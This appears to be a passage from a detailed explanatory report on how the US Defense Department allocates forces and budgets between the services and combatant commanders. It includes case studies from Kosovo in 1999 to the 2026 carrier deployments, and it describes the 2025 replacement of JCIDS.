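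Commanders should be able to see more easily what a request would do to the rest of the force. The Global Force Management Data Initiative was meant to combine the services' separate records of units' location, readiness and availability. More than fifteen years after it began, Lee wrote, it was still unfinished, partly because the services' readiness data were hard to standardize. With a working system, Central Command in the imaginary dispute could have seen the shortage at month 9 before it asked for the fifth brigade. The Secretary could also have checked whether the Army had set its red line too low.

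Lee conceded that commanders have no incentive to ask for less. Better data would therefore restrain them only if the services or the Joint Staff used it to challenge weak requests and the Secretary was willing to reject some. Reed proposed to change the incentive by assigning more of the force to commanders at the start, so that they would have units of their own to protect.

Lee also wanted officers and civilian staff to learn how GFM works before they had to use it. The Chairman's 2015 instruction on military education required officers to study it, but the 2020 revision dropped the requirement.

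To strengthen oversight, Lee supported House and Senate bills introduced in 2021 that would have required an annual report and a briefing by the Secretary on allocation. The Joint Staff's 2026 manual now covers reports to Congress, data tools, and education. An annual report can show lawmakers that the department keeps overusing the same units, but it will usually arrive too late for them to stop a particular deployment.

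## What happened when services and commanders disagreed over forces

Most disagreements over forces leave no public trace, because the orders that settle them are classified. The cases below became known because people died, because a war made them famous or because an admiral talked to reporters. As a result, they overrepresent disputes that a service lost. If the Army talks a commander out of a request by telephone, or the Secretary quietly turns the request down, historians have little evidence of it. The cases can show what kinds of checks have appeared and how officials got past them, but not how often services prevail.

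These disputes all concern the use of existing forces, because disputes over buying drones and armored vehicles went through other channels. The Kosovo dispute happened six years before the department introduced GFM, although the services could already nonconcur.

### Apache helicopters for Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. General Wesley Clark headed both European Command and NATO's military command. Yugoslav troops could hide from jets flying at medium altitude, so Clark wanted to add 24 Army Apache attack helicopters, with rocket launchers to suppress air defenses. This force became Task Force Hawk. *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, traces the argument over it almost day by day.

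The Joint Staff received Clark's request on March 26, two days after the bombing began, and passed it to the four services for comment. Clark had planned to base the helicopters in Macedonia, but on March 29 its government prohibited offensive operations from its soil, and the plan shifted to Albania. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps all formally objected.

The Army argued that the deployment would introduce ground forces, contrary to US policy. It also argued that Yugoslav troops were too dispersed to offer many good targets but could still threaten the task force, and that Apaches normally fight alongside ground units, which would be absent here. The Marine Corps expected high losses. The Air Force worried about the burden on its transport aircraft, and the Navy disliked a proposal to fire Army missiles from its ships.

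Only the Air Force complained mainly about the strain of supplying the force. The Army and the Marine Corps argued that the mission was a bad idea, so services sometimes object to more than the wear on their own units.

On April 1 Clark briefed the Chairman, the service chiefs and Secretary William Cohen by video. The meeting ended without a decision. The National Security Council reportedly thought the department should resolve the matter itself. Cohen and the Chairman then backed Clark, and the council recommended deployment. President Clinton approved it on April 3, eight days after the request arrived, over the objections of three of the four services.

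Deploying the helicopters to Albania took longer than getting permission. The first eleven Apaches landed on April 21, two days before Clark's target date, and the task force reported full readiness for deep attacks on May 7, six weeks after the request. RAND's historians list the Joint Chiefs' early opposition as one of eight causes of the delay. Heavy rain turned the helicopter parking area to mud, and the airport was already crowded with relief flights. Congress had also barred the department from spending money on a deployment to Albania until the President certified the need, so Army planners could not travel there early to prepare the site. Because Albania lacked the NATO troops who would have protected the base in Macedonia, the task force grew from about 1,700 people to 5,100.

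Only Macedonia issued an outright veto. A planned second rocket force also never deployed, after the State Department opposed basing it in Croatia and Hungary had political problems with missiles being launched from its territory. The Secretary could overrule the Army but had no authority over Macedonia, Hungary or the State Department.

The Apaches never fought. Clinton had approved their deployment but not their use in combat, and senior officers were still arguing about whether to use them when the war ended in June. After two Apache pilots died in training accidents in Albania, there was little willingness to send the remaining helicopters into Kosovo. The task force did help the air campaign by locating targets with its radars and drones.

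The objectors seem fairly well justified in hindsight, but the episode reflects less well on the Army. Brigadier General Richard Cody, the task force's deputy commander for aviation, later wrote in an internal memorandum that the pilots sent from Germany had lacked the necessary proficiency and equipment, as Lopez reported for FlightGlobal. Army officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they did not routinely train for such a mission, according to *Kosovo Air Operations*. The Army's formal appeal had failed within days, but its earlier decisions about what to train for delayed Clark by weeks, although nobody had made them to restrain him.

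### The Iraq surge, 2007

By late 2006 Iraq was close to civil war, and President George W. Bush was looking for a new strategy. The White House and outside advisers, rather than the commanders, pressed for a much larger force. General John Abizaid, who headed Central Command, had told senators in November that more American troops were not the answer. General George Casey, who commanded in Iraq, was prepared to accept about two more brigades.

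The Joint Chiefs worried that sending more troops to Iraq would exhaust the Army and Marine Corps and leave too few ready units for a crisis elsewhere. Bush went to the Pentagon on December 13, 2006, to hear them. The next day General Peter Schoomaker, the Army's chief of staff, warned a commission set up by Congress that the active Army would break at its current pace unless it got more soldiers and freer use of the reserves. Bush later recalled telling the chiefs that losing in Iraq would be a surer way to break the force.

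On January 10, 2007, Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq, including five brigades for Baghdad. The next day the new defense secretary, Robert Gates, recommended adding 92,000 people to the ground forces over five years: 65,000 soldiers and 27,000 Marines. This answered the chiefs' main complaint, and it looks like they got it in exchange for their support. But the evidence for a bargain is circumstantial, and two long wars were reason enough to enlarge the Army.

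The growth also came too late to relieve the surge brigades, because the Army could not recruit and train new brigades in a few months. In April Gates lengthened Army tours in Iraq and Afghanistan from 12 months to 15, with a year at home between them. The resulting deployment-to-dwell ratio of 1:0.8 was the sort of strain the chiefs had worried about.

The chiefs had appealed directly to the President. They may also have raised the cost of the decision, but taxpayers paid for the larger Army, and the commander in Iraq gave up nothing for the extra brigades. Violence in Iraq fell steeply by 2008, but historians still disagree about how much the extra troops contributed, so it is far from clear that a veto would have been good.

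### Destroyers based in Japan, 2017

In 2017 two Navy destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died aboard USS Fitzgerald in June, and ten aboard USS John S. McCain in August. The Navy and the commanders had no well-known dispute beforehand. Commanders wanted ships in the western Pacific, and the Navy kept supplying them even after it stopped leaving their crews time to train.

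GAO had been studying these ships for years. In *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton (2017), a GAO director, gave the Senate their planned schedules. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were to spend 26 percent of their time training and 19 percent deployed. Those based in Japan were to spend 67 percent of their time deployed and the rest in maintenance, with no time set aside for training. Their crews practiced while under way or in the short gaps between voyages, which Navy personnel called "train on the margins."

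Crews have to renew certifications in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. In January 2015, 7 percent of the certifications for the Japan-based cruiser and destroyer crews had expired. By June 2017, the month of the first collision, 37 percent had expired, more than two-thirds of them at least five months earlier. The Maritime Executive reported from a congressional hearing that eight of the eleven ships had expired seamanship certifications. Further GAO documents showed that Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and McCain lacked six of ten, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to those findings.

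A lapsed certificate does not prove that a valid one would have prevented a collision. The Navy had also cut crew sizes in the early 2000s without sound analysis, and Pendleton reported that some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. Late maintenance affected 107 of 169 surface ships between fiscal years 2011 and 2016, and the fleet lost 6,603 days of training and operations as a result. At a House hearing on the Navy's own reviews, a member blamed increased operational demand for gaps in crews, training and certification, but added that temporary budgets were making matters worse.

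In May 2015 GAO recommended a sustainable schedule for all ships based overseas. The department agreed. It also told GAO that year that the Navy was well aware of the risk and had accepted it "to provide increased presence to meet combatant commander requirements". Later in 2015 the department reported that it had drawn up new schedules, but in August 2017 Pacific Fleet officials said that those for the Japan-based cruisers and destroyers were still under review.

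Lee's hope that better data would discipline requests does not fit this case well. The officials concerned had the data, and chose presence.

That December, the Navy Secretary's office published a strategic review that traced the trouble partly to the Navy's relationship with commanders. As Defense News (2017) summarized it, the Navy could not say no to combatant commanders' requests, even with a smaller fleet and a limited budget. The Navy had carried a wartime "must do" culture into peacetime and sacrificed long-term readiness for the mission at hand. According to the U.S. Navy's own summary, departures from accepted standards had gone on for so long that they had become normal, and the reviewers did not trace the damage to any single decision.

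"Could not say no" conflates a legal duty with a habit. The Navy had to obey the Secretary's orders, but it was free to object to them and habitually did not. The reviewers evidently thought this habit could change. The Maritime Executive quoted them as writing that the Navy "will sometimes have to say no", and they added that this would reduce its presence around the world in the short term.

ExecutiveGov's *Navy's Strategic Readiness Review Recommends More Training for Surface Warfare Officers* reports that the review also proposed that GFM set a maximum peacetime force and raised possible amendments to the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Such a ceiling would be firmer than a service's red line if the Secretary backed it, because a commander could not dismiss it as the Navy's opinion of its own workload. But the Secretary could presumably still raise it in a crisis.

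The case fits poorly with Reed's argument that commanders would look after forces assigned to them. The destroyers belonged to the Pacific Fleet, which was Pacific Command's naval component. A regional commander who keeps ships permanently nearby has good reason to use them, and less reason to send them away to train for a danger that may never arise.

After the McCain collision, the chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, ordered an operational pause across all fleets. The Navy could therefore interrupt operations for safety when it had to, but it did so only briefly and after sailors had died. Until then, none of the five forms of check had visibly worked.

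### Carriers for Central Command, 2019 to 2021

Aircraft carriers are few, and commanders value them because their jets can operate without a host country's permission. By 2019, carriers had been under strain for years. Carrier group deployments averaged 6.4 months from 2008 to 2011, but three groups that deployed in 2015 were away for nine months, according to Pendleton.

In May 2019 the United States sent USS Abraham Lincoln to the Middle East as tension with Iran rose. Its replacement, USS Harry S. Truman, then developed an electrical fault and could not leave port on time, so Lincoln stayed deployed for a total of 294 days.

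USS Nimitz followed in 2020. On December 31, acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller ordered it home, then reversed the order on January 3, citing Iranian threats against President Trump. Nimitz's sailors spent 341 days at sea, according to *USS Gerald R. Ford's 'record-breaking' deployment could last 11 months* (Schogol, 2026). In February 2021, USS Dwight D. Eisenhower deployed again, about six months after coming home. That summer, USS Ronald Reagan left its base in Japan to cover the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

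Central Command's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, argued that carriers helped deter Iran. Little is public about what the Navy's leaders told the Secretary in reply, so it is unclear whether they appealed. When Truman broke down, the shortage of carriers kept Lincoln's crew at sea rather than leaving Central Command without a carrier.

An extension is also an easier decision than a new deployment, because the ship is already there with a trained crew and the damage appears only later, in a distant shipyard. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, then-Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin approved a longer deployment for USS Gerald R. Ford and its escorts (Correll, 2023, *Ford carrier strike group deployment extended amid Israel-Hamas war*).

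### USS Gerald R. Ford, 2025–26

Ford left Norfolk, Virginia, on June 24, 2025, on a planned seven-month deployment and went first to the Mediterranean. In October President Trump sent it to the Caribbean, where it took part in the operation that ended with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By mid-January the seven months were nearly over, and Trump was weighing military action against Iran.

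Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, told reporters that the carrier Ford would be an "invaluable option" for anything the President wanted to do, but that extending its deployment would get "some pushback" from his office (Defense One, *CNO cautions against extending carrier’s deployment for Iran ops*, 2026). He said that sailors plan their lives around a seven-month deployment and that shipyards sign contracts expecting the ship to arrive on time. After eight or nine months at sea, he said, parts the Navy had not expected to replace need repair, so the job grows and the bill may run into the next budget cycle. Caudle also said that he would see whether there was something else he could do, and that the sailors would rise to the occasion if the order came.

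About a month later Trump ordered Ford to the Middle East. "We'll need it if we don't make a deal", he said of the negotiations with Iran. The crew had already had one extension and expected to get home in early March. Altman (2026), in *Navy’s Top Admiral Previously Said He Would “Push Back”*, could not establish whether Caudle had objected in private or proposed an alternative.

Caudle had little to propose. The Navy had ten active carriers, of which one was already in the region and another was based in Japan. At least three were in maintenance, two were preparing to deploy and two had recently returned.

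The war with Iran began on February 28. On March 12 a fire in Ford's laundry destroyed more than 100 sailors' beds, but the ship was launching aircraft again two days later, according to Caudle. That month Admiral Jim Kilby, the vice chief, said the deployment would last about 11 months and would affect the ship's return, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Ford reached Norfolk on May 16, after 326 days. In April, Navy Times had already called the deployment the longest since the Vietnam War (Ceder 2026, *USS Gerald R. Ford breaks record for longest post-Vietnam deployment*), although Nimitz's 341 days make that doubtful.

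Later events supported Caudle's warnings about cost, though his resistance was less successful. In May he said the pace of operations would force him to start changing training that summer for lack of money, according to Breaking Defense's *After Middle East ops, Navy to start feeling funding crunch this summer* (2026). Ford arrived at Norfolk Naval Shipyard on July 7, needing repairs for fire damage as well as its scheduled work. A week later, Representatives Courtney and Norcross (2026) asked the Navy how long the work would take, what it would cost, and how the extension would change the maintenance schedule for the other carriers.

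They had reason to ask. Eisenhower had also made an extended deployment, and the Navy had expected to finish repairing it in July 2025. Altman reported that the ship was still not ready in February 2026.

An appeal is the only one of the five checks that Caudle may have used, and he announced it publicly in advance. That could have made the order a little more politically damaging, but it did not visibly delay it. The limited number of carriers narrowed the President's choices, but it again made the ship already at sea the likelier choice, and the Navy paid for the repairs.

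The long deployments continued after Ford came home:

| Carrier | Left home | Returned | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald R. Ford | June 2025 | May 2026 | 326 days |
| Abraham Lincoln | November 2025 | October 2026 | more than ten months |
| George H.W. Bush | March 2026 | still deployed in mid-November | about a year expected |

Lincoln's deployment included a record 265 days at sea (Phillips, 2026, *USS Abraham Lincoln returns to home port after near-record deployment*). In November the Navy extended Bush again, and its sailors' families were preparing for a year apart (Oliverio, 2026, *USS George H.W. Bush families told to prepare for year-long deployment*). Later that month USS Theodore Roosevelt replaced USS George Washington in the Middle East (Ceder, 2026, *USS Theodore Roosevelt replaces USS George Washington in the Middle East*). George Washington is based in Japan, so the commander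 responsible for deterring China had been lending a carrier to the war with Iran, much as in 2021.

In January Caudle had said he would resist an extension, but by the autumn he was mostly trying to make extensions predictable. At the end of August he told sailors that longer deployments would probably continue "until I can grow the Navy we need" (Nieberg, 2026, *Top Navy officer says troops should expect ‘longer deployments’ despite 7-month goal*). He wanted to change the habit of extending ships "in these small chunks", which left families unable to plan, and was working on it with the other Joint Chiefs. He was also reconsidering how one carrier group hands over to the next and where ships could make port calls, according to Janes.

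### How much of commanders' demand the services meet

Commanders got most of the disputed forces, but they have also requested many others that they did not get. In March 2014 Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then chief of naval operations, told Congress that the Navy would need about 450 ships to meet all of the combatant commanders' requests, more than one and a half times as many as it had. In February 2017 Admiral William Moran, then vice chief, testified that the Navy could meet only about 40 percent of the demand from regional commanders. Demand here means what commanders wanted, which is much more than the Secretary approved.

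Moran's figure and the review published later that year can both be right, although the review described a Navy unable to refuse commanders' requests. Commanders got no more than half of what they wanted, but even that was more than the fleet could supply while keeping its crews trained.

The unmet 60 percent is weak evidence of restraint, because commanders lose very little by asking for more than they need. A commander who needs four destroyers and expects to receive 40 percent of any request would sensibly ask for ten. The Navy then sends four, and the other six are counted as refusals even though the commander has what the mission needed. If every commander learns to do this, the share of demand met falls even though they all still get the forces they need.

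No public figures show how much commanders padded their requests. Some of the unmet requests were surely sincere, since a commander facing a hostile navy can always find a use for another destroyer. The statistics can also understate demand, because they leave out any requests that red lines discouraged.

The services have an incentive to quote a large shortfall because it helps them ask Congress for money. In May 2026 General Eric Smith, the commandant of the Marine Corps, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the country could not sustain three amphibious groups at sea, each carrying a Marine expeditionary unit. He said the country had 31 amphibious ships and needed closer to 40. He may well be right, but keeping three groups at sea is a goal the Marine Corps and Navy share, so missing it is not the same as turning down a combatant commander.

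Trends in demand are also hard to interpret. In one report, GAO described demand for Navy ships as rising while the fleet shrank by 18 percent from its 1998 size, but also noted that defense officials thought overall demand had been falling since 2013. The Air Force lost 58 percent of its fighter and bomber squadrons between 1991 and 2015, while commanders' demand for its forces held steady.

The number of ships deployed is harder to inflate. The Navy's fleet shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017, but Pendleton reported that the number deployed overseas stayed at about 100 and each ship deployed more. If the smaller fleet had restrained commanders in proportion, that number would have fallen to about 83. *On the Posture of the United States Navy* (Caudle, 2026) gave almost the same figure in May 2026, about 100 ships at sea each day from a fleet of 291.

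## How commanders press their needs into service budgets

When a commander asks for an existing brigade, the Army has to object if it wants to keep the brigade at home, but in the budget process the commander has to object. The services write the first draft of what the department will buy, and a commander who wants something else has to persuade them to change it or the Secretary to overrule them. The draft covers five years, so anything the Army leaves out will probably still be missing when a later commander asks for it.

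### The budget process step by step

Secretary Robert McNamara introduced the first version of PPBE in the early 1960s so that the department would compare forces by purpose over several years instead of dividing each year's money among the services. The steps overlap, so while Congress debates one year's budget, the services are already drafting the next. The Chairman's instruction CJCSI 8501.01C, reissued in March 2024, governs how commanders and the Joint Staff take part in the process.

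In planning, the Secretary's staff turns the national defense strategy into guidance that tells the services what to emphasize and how much money to assume they will have. At this stage a commander can submit an integrated priority list, which ranks the gaps that put the command's missions at risk. The Joint Staff analyzes the lists, and the Chairman uses them in a program recommendation to the Secretary, who approves the guidance.

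Each service then drafts a Program Objective Memorandum, its proposal for people, units and equipment over the next five years. A commander presses for items in this draft mainly through the command's service components, and service headquarters weighs them against everything else the service must pay for. The civilian secretary of the military department approves the result, within the Secretary of Defense's guidance.

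The services normally submit their proposals in the summer, and the Secretary's program review follows. The Secretary's analysts in the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) check the proposals against the guidance. A commander who has failed to persuade a service can submit an issue paper asking for a change. The service then has to defend its choice, and analysts work out what the alternatives would cost. Section 153 of Title 10 also requires the Chairman to advise the Secretary on how well the services' proposals match the commanders' priorities. The Deputy Secretary usually runs the review and settles most disputes.

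Budget staff meanwhile examine the first of the five years in detail, and the Secretary may order more changes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the department typically sends the result to the White House budget office in December, and the President usually sends a budget to Congress in February. A commander can still warn the Secretary about a late cut, but by then nearly all the money is planned for other programs. Congress makes the final decision.

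During execution the services spend what Congress has provided. According to the Congressional Research Service, they compare results with the Secretary's guidance, and the Secretary's staff reviews those assessments and recommends changes in coordination with the Chairman. A commander can report that promised equipment has not arrived. The service can move small sums to fix the problem, but congressional committees must agree before it moves large ones.

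The commander's requests do not bind the service at any of these steps, but a service that ignores them risks a dispute in the program review, where it may lose funding for something it values more. Commanders can also seek money elsewhere, through unfunded priority lists, urgent needs requests and regional funds.

### Integrated priority lists

Before the 1980s, commanders had little formal part in the budget. They told their service components what they needed, and the components told the services. In November 1984, Deputy Secretary William Taft ordered changes that let commanders send ranked lists of their needs directly to the Secretary and the Chairman. The services also had to include an annex in their program proposals showing how they had responded. The annex let reviewers see what a service had left out, but it did not force the service to fund anything.

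The Army War College's *Integrated Priority Lists (IPLs)* describes the modern list as an annual submission, limited to critical issues that need the attention of the Secretary or the Chairman. The commander puts gaps across all the services in a single ranking, within a financial limit. European Command therefore has to decide whether it needs air defense more than bridges, even though different parts of the Army, or different services, might supply them.

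The ranking reduces some of the padding that distorts requests for forces, because a commander who ranks destroyers first has to rank something else second. The constraint is still fairly weak because the commander is ranking uses of someone else's money, so European Command gives up nothing it already has when it ranks bridges third.

The Joint Staff then combines the lists. For the fiscal year 2007 budget, it worked with the Secretary's program analysts to reduce lists from nine commanders to fewer than ten gaps that needed urgent funding, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. The commanders had submitted their lists in November 2004, almost two years before the fiscal year began.

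Several years later the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a board of senior officers, met on March 20 to finish a similar ranking. Inside Defense reported that the ranking would help guide investment in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. It was classified because it amounted to a list of the military's weak points. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what commanders ranked highest with what the services later bought, which would be the best way to measure commanders' influence.

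Merging the lists probably helps needs that several commanders share. If five of them want better defenses against drones, the Joint Staff can present one large gap backed by five four-star officers. A commander who alone needs equipment for Arctic winters has a harder time. Merging also makes gaps less specific, and a service can more easily claim to have closed a gap called "base defense" than one that specifies forty launchers at six named airfields.

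### Service components

US Army Europe and Africa is the Army component of European Command. Its commanding general takes operational orders from European Command's commander but asks Army headquarters for money. Army headquarters compares that request with those of other Army organizations, including the schools and the commands that develop new weapons. Army boards also strongly influence the careers of the officers who write the request.

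The component's position can help the combatant commander. If European Command reports that its tanks cannot cross rivers fast enough, its Army component can translate this into terms that Army budget staff can use: the size of a bridging company, the model of bridge, the number of soldiers and the cost for each year. A component general who knows which Army program has money left over may have more success getting funds than a joint headquarters with a better argument.

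The same general can also weaken the request. If Army headquarters has made clear that long-range missiles come first, the component has a reason to rank bridges lower in its own submission than European Command did, and it can do so without disobeying an order. The combatant commander has some leverage, because an officer cannot normally take the component post without the commander's agreement.

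Some gaps are not clearly any one component's responsibility. For example, when Army and Air Force units share an airfield that needs protection from small drones, each service may reasonably think the other should pay. The commander can put the problem on the priority list, but each component may then tell its headquarters that the job is mainly the other service's.

The combatant command headquarters that write the priority lists also depend on the services for money. The Defense Department assigns one military department to support each headquarters, and the Army supports European Command's.

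### Requirements, and who used to approve them

Before a service starts a large program, it needs a requirement as well as money. A requirement is an approved statement of what the new equipment has to do. For 22 years, the services and the Joint Staff handled these statements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS).

The process began with a study of what a mission required. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council then decided whether existing forces left a gap. If they did, a sponsor, usually a service, wrote an initial capabilities document with possible solutions, such as buying equipment. The Joint Staff collected comments on the document, the sponsor answered them, and the council had to approve the result, as the Congressional Research Service explains. More detailed documents followed before production.

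GAO's *Defense Management* (2011) found that the department had begun giving commanders opportunities to contribute while staff identified, analyzed and validated gaps, even before a 2009 law on weapons buying required the council to seek their input.

The commanders' actual influence seems to have been modest. GAO had reported in 2008 that the services sponsored almost 70 percent of new proposals, with little involvement from the combatant commands. Validation could take up to ten months on average, and the council had approved virtually all proposals since 2003, which left the services to choose between needs when they divided up their money. However, sponsors may have dropped weak proposals before the council saw them, in which case the approval rate understates the council's influence.

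The council's membership also favored the services. The Vice Chairman leads it, and the other members are senior officers from the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. Commanders advise the council on matters that affect their commands, but they are not members.

### What replaced JCIDS

On August 20, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to shut JCIDS down within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Under a version of the memorandum dated November 7, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), each service now approves its own requirements, except where the law demands joint approval. The council instead ranks "Key Operational Problems" each year, meaning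 difficulties the joint force faces in carrying out its strategy.

A problem of this kind might be stated as getting heavy forces across a wide river under missile attack, without specifying a bridge. A new Mission Engineering and Integration Activity studies the highest-ranked problems, talks to companies and runs experiments to see which combinations of equipment and tactics might work. It can recommend solutions for funding.

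The Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman, connects this work to the budget. In each budget cycle, it considers the highest-ranked problems and any topics its chairs add, and it can recommend starting, changing or ending programs. The chairs' joint decisions go into the budget without further review unless the Deputy Secretary directs otherwise.

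The board also has a source of money, the Joint Acceleration Reserve. CAPE proposes a share of the department's total for the reserve, which is held back when the Secretary's staff tells the services how much they can plan to spend. During the program review, CAPE distributes the reserve according to the board's decisions, and the money enters the services' budget requests. Under the older arrangement, a commander had to get money away from a service that had already planned to use it, whereas no service has yet planned around the reserve.

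The effect of CAPE's holdback depends on its size, which the memorandum does not specify. If CAPE held back 1 percent, the services and defense agencies would still write the first plan for the other 99 percent. The board may single out a service's own requirement to be changed or terminated, but only "by exception".

Congress changed the council's legal basis soon afterwards in the 2026 defense authorization act, which the President signed on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had described the aim as removing "bureaucratic validation of service requirements" so the council could concentrate on joint problems.

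As amended, *10 U.S.C. § 181* (OpenJurist) makes each service chief responsible for that service's requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council can recommend joint requirements, but these should describe the problem without prescribing a particular solution. The council must also work with combatant commanders to compile, refine and rank joint problems.

Congress made a small change of wording that favors commanders. The council previously had to "strongly consider" the service chiefs' views on proposed capabilities but only to "consider" commanders' input, and only on part of its work. Congress moved the word "strongly" from the chiefs' views to the commanders' input and extended the duty to consider that input to the council's whole mission. The difference between considering and strongly considering seems hard to enforce, but a commander can at least quote the wording to a council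 that has ignored a submission.

### How far the new bodies work, and whether commanders have a voice in them

The reserve was to begin with the budget for fiscal year 2027, which started on October 1, 2026, so even a program funded at the first opportunity would hardly have produced any equipment by December. The first cycle was also rushed, because Feinberg's memorandum appeared in late August, when the services have normally finished most of their proposals. The better early test is whether the board has paid for something important that a service had left out. No such program appears in the memorandum or in the official slides from the Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS).

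The slides do show how the Joint Staff's paperwork has changed. Services now choose the format of their own documents and must give the council only certain data. Commanders have a separate document, a "CCMD Derived Requirement", which states a specific need as a task, the conditions for carrying it out and the standard to be met. A commander could state, for example, that a tank battalion must cross a 200-meter river within six hours while under drone attack. Such a requirement leaves less room for interpretation than an entry called "mobility" on a merged list.

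According to the same slides, the board's direct funding avoids the delays of the services' ordinary program proposals. If a gap comes to light in August, after the Army has submitted its proposal, the board could still add money for it to that year's budget during the autumn review, which might save the commander a year. But the reserve does not shorten the time Congress takes to pass the budget or a factory takes to build the equipment.

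Commanders have more influence over the choice of problems than over the money. The memorandum requires the Joint Staff to keep receiving and ranking their needs, and the law gives their input extra weight in the council. But the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman hold the deciding votes on the board. CAPE's director and a Joint Staff director choose the advisers for each board meeting, and may draw them from the advisers whom the law assigns to the council. Those include combatant commanders when the council considers matters that affect their commands. The two directors might well invite European Command to a meeting about river crossings, but the memorandum does not require them to.

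The reform also removes a check that helped commanders. Under JCIDS, joint staff could object if, for instance, the Army wrote a requirement for a radio that could not communicate with Air Force aircraft. Now that the services approve their own requirements, commanders may discover such problems later, when changes cost more. The engineering activity is supposed to find ways to connect the services' equipment, but it works on the highest-ranked problems and whatever else the board assigns, so it may never examine an ordinary radio.

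The board and the reserve are also less secure than the council. Congress did not write them into section 181, so a later Secretary could abolish them with another memorandum.

### An imaginary bridging company

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 an exercise in Poland goes badly. A tank brigade takes two days to cross the Vistula because too few Army engineers in the region have bridges that can carry modern tanks. European Command wants one more bridging company in Poland at all times.

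The Army has six such companies. If each spends two periods at home for every period abroad, the Army can keep 6/3 = 2 deployed. A seventh would raise this to 7/3, only a third of a company more. To keep one more company in Poland all year round by rotation, the Army would need three new ones, so Army budget staff count European Command's request for one company as the cost of three.

Say that each company costs $100 million to equip and $30 million a year to run. The Army offers a compromise, and the dispute proceeds like this:

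| Date | Fiscal year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 2027 | European Command ranks the gap third on its priority list |
| March 2027 | 2027 | The Joint Staff merges it with a similar gap in South Korea |
| Summer 2027 | 2027 | The Army's program for 2029–2033 includes one company, starting in 2030 |
| Autumn 2027 | 2028 | European Command submits an issue paper asking for three companies, starting in 2029 |
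| December 2027 | 2028 | The Deputy Secretary has moved the one company forward to 2029, and the budget goes to the White House |
| February 2028 | 2028 | The President sends the budget to Congress |
| January 2029 | 2029 | Congress passes the budget three months late |
| Spring 2029 | 2029 | The Army signs a contract for the bridges |
| Early 2031 | 2031 | The first bridges arrive and soldiers begin training on them |
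| May 2032 | 2032 | The company is ready to deploy |

In May 2032, five and a half years after the priority list, the new company can go to Poland for nine months in every 27. The commander who signed the list has probably left, since most commanders serve about three years. That commander's successor may have left too, and the third commander may think drones have made bridges a poor investment.

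Allocation is faster. The Secretary's Orders Book goes to the Secretary for signature about every three weeks, so the Secretary would sign some 95 of them between November 2026 and May 2032. European Command could use one of the first to borrow an existing bridging company and have it in Poland within months. This is the sensible choice for an impatient commander, but it adds to the wear on the Army's six existing companies, and the Army may then want to pay for repairs before it forms a seventh.

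The Army has much more power in budgeting than in allocation. If it left the new company out of its program in 2027 and nobody reversed the decision, there would be no company for a Secretary to order to Poland in 2032. But the Army's planners would have been thinking about missiles and payrolls when they made that decision, so the shortage would restrict a sound operation as much as a foolish one.

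The Joint Acceleration Reserve could change the outcome in 2027. If the council had ranked river crossings high enough, the board might pay for the other two companies, and the money would go into the Army's budget request for fiscal year 2029. These two would arrive no sooner than the first. Their running costs of $60 million a year would continue long after the board had moved on to other problems, and the Army would probably have to cover them in its later programs. If it did not, European Command might get the bridges without enough trained soldiers to use them.

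### Portfolio managers and the reform commission

The department had tried to loosen the services' hold on programs before. In September 2006 Deputy Secretary Gordon England began a trial in four fields: command and control, communications networks, intelligence and surveillance, and logistics. A manager for each field examined all its programs, whichever service was paying for them. Two of the managers were combatant commands, Joint Forces Command for command and control and Transportation Command for logistics.

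Transportation Command could therefore compare Army trucks, Navy supply ships and Air Force transport aircraft, and recommend moving money from one to another. A single service had little reason to make that comparison, because money saved in its own budget might pay for another service's equipment.

In 2008 the department extended the idea to nine fields and issued a directive to make it permanent. Under the directive, the managers gave advice but could not decide anything on their own. A service that disliked the advice could make its own case to the Deputy Secretary, who had to choose. The trial probably improved what senior officials knew about duplication and gaps, but it gave neither combatant command control of money, and Joint Forces Command closed in 2011. The 2025 memorandum calls for rewriting the same directive, so portfolio management has survived, but the reserve is now supposed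 to supply the money the managers lacked.

In the 2022 defense authorization act, Congress set up a 14-member commission to examine PPBE and consider alternatives. The commission's final report, published in March 2024, made 28 recommendations in five areas (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The first was to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System.

The commission found that the Secretary's planning guidance often came too late and did not set clear enough priorities to shape what the services proposed. This weakens commanders' influence, because their best argument in the program review is that a service has departed from that guidance. If the guidance lists thirty priorities without ranking them, the Army can leave out bridges and still show that it followed several of the others.

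The commission mainly proposed strengthening central direction. The Secretary would issue firmer guidance, linked more closely to money, and analysts would study major choices throughout the year instead of rushing through them in the autumn. The services would still build the proposals. Commanders would gain if the Secretary adopted their priorities early, but the commission did not propose giving them the services' program money to distribute.

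The department has adopted some of the commission's recommendations. After the interim report in 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks told staff to carry out the changes the department could make on its own authority. Many of these concerned data, training and communication with Congress. The department has not made the central change. In the 2025 memorandum, Feinberg ordered that all other elements of PPBE "shall continue" alongside the new reserve. The new board shares the commission's aim of connecting strategy to money, but only for selected problems, not the whole budget.

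### Why the services keep the budget

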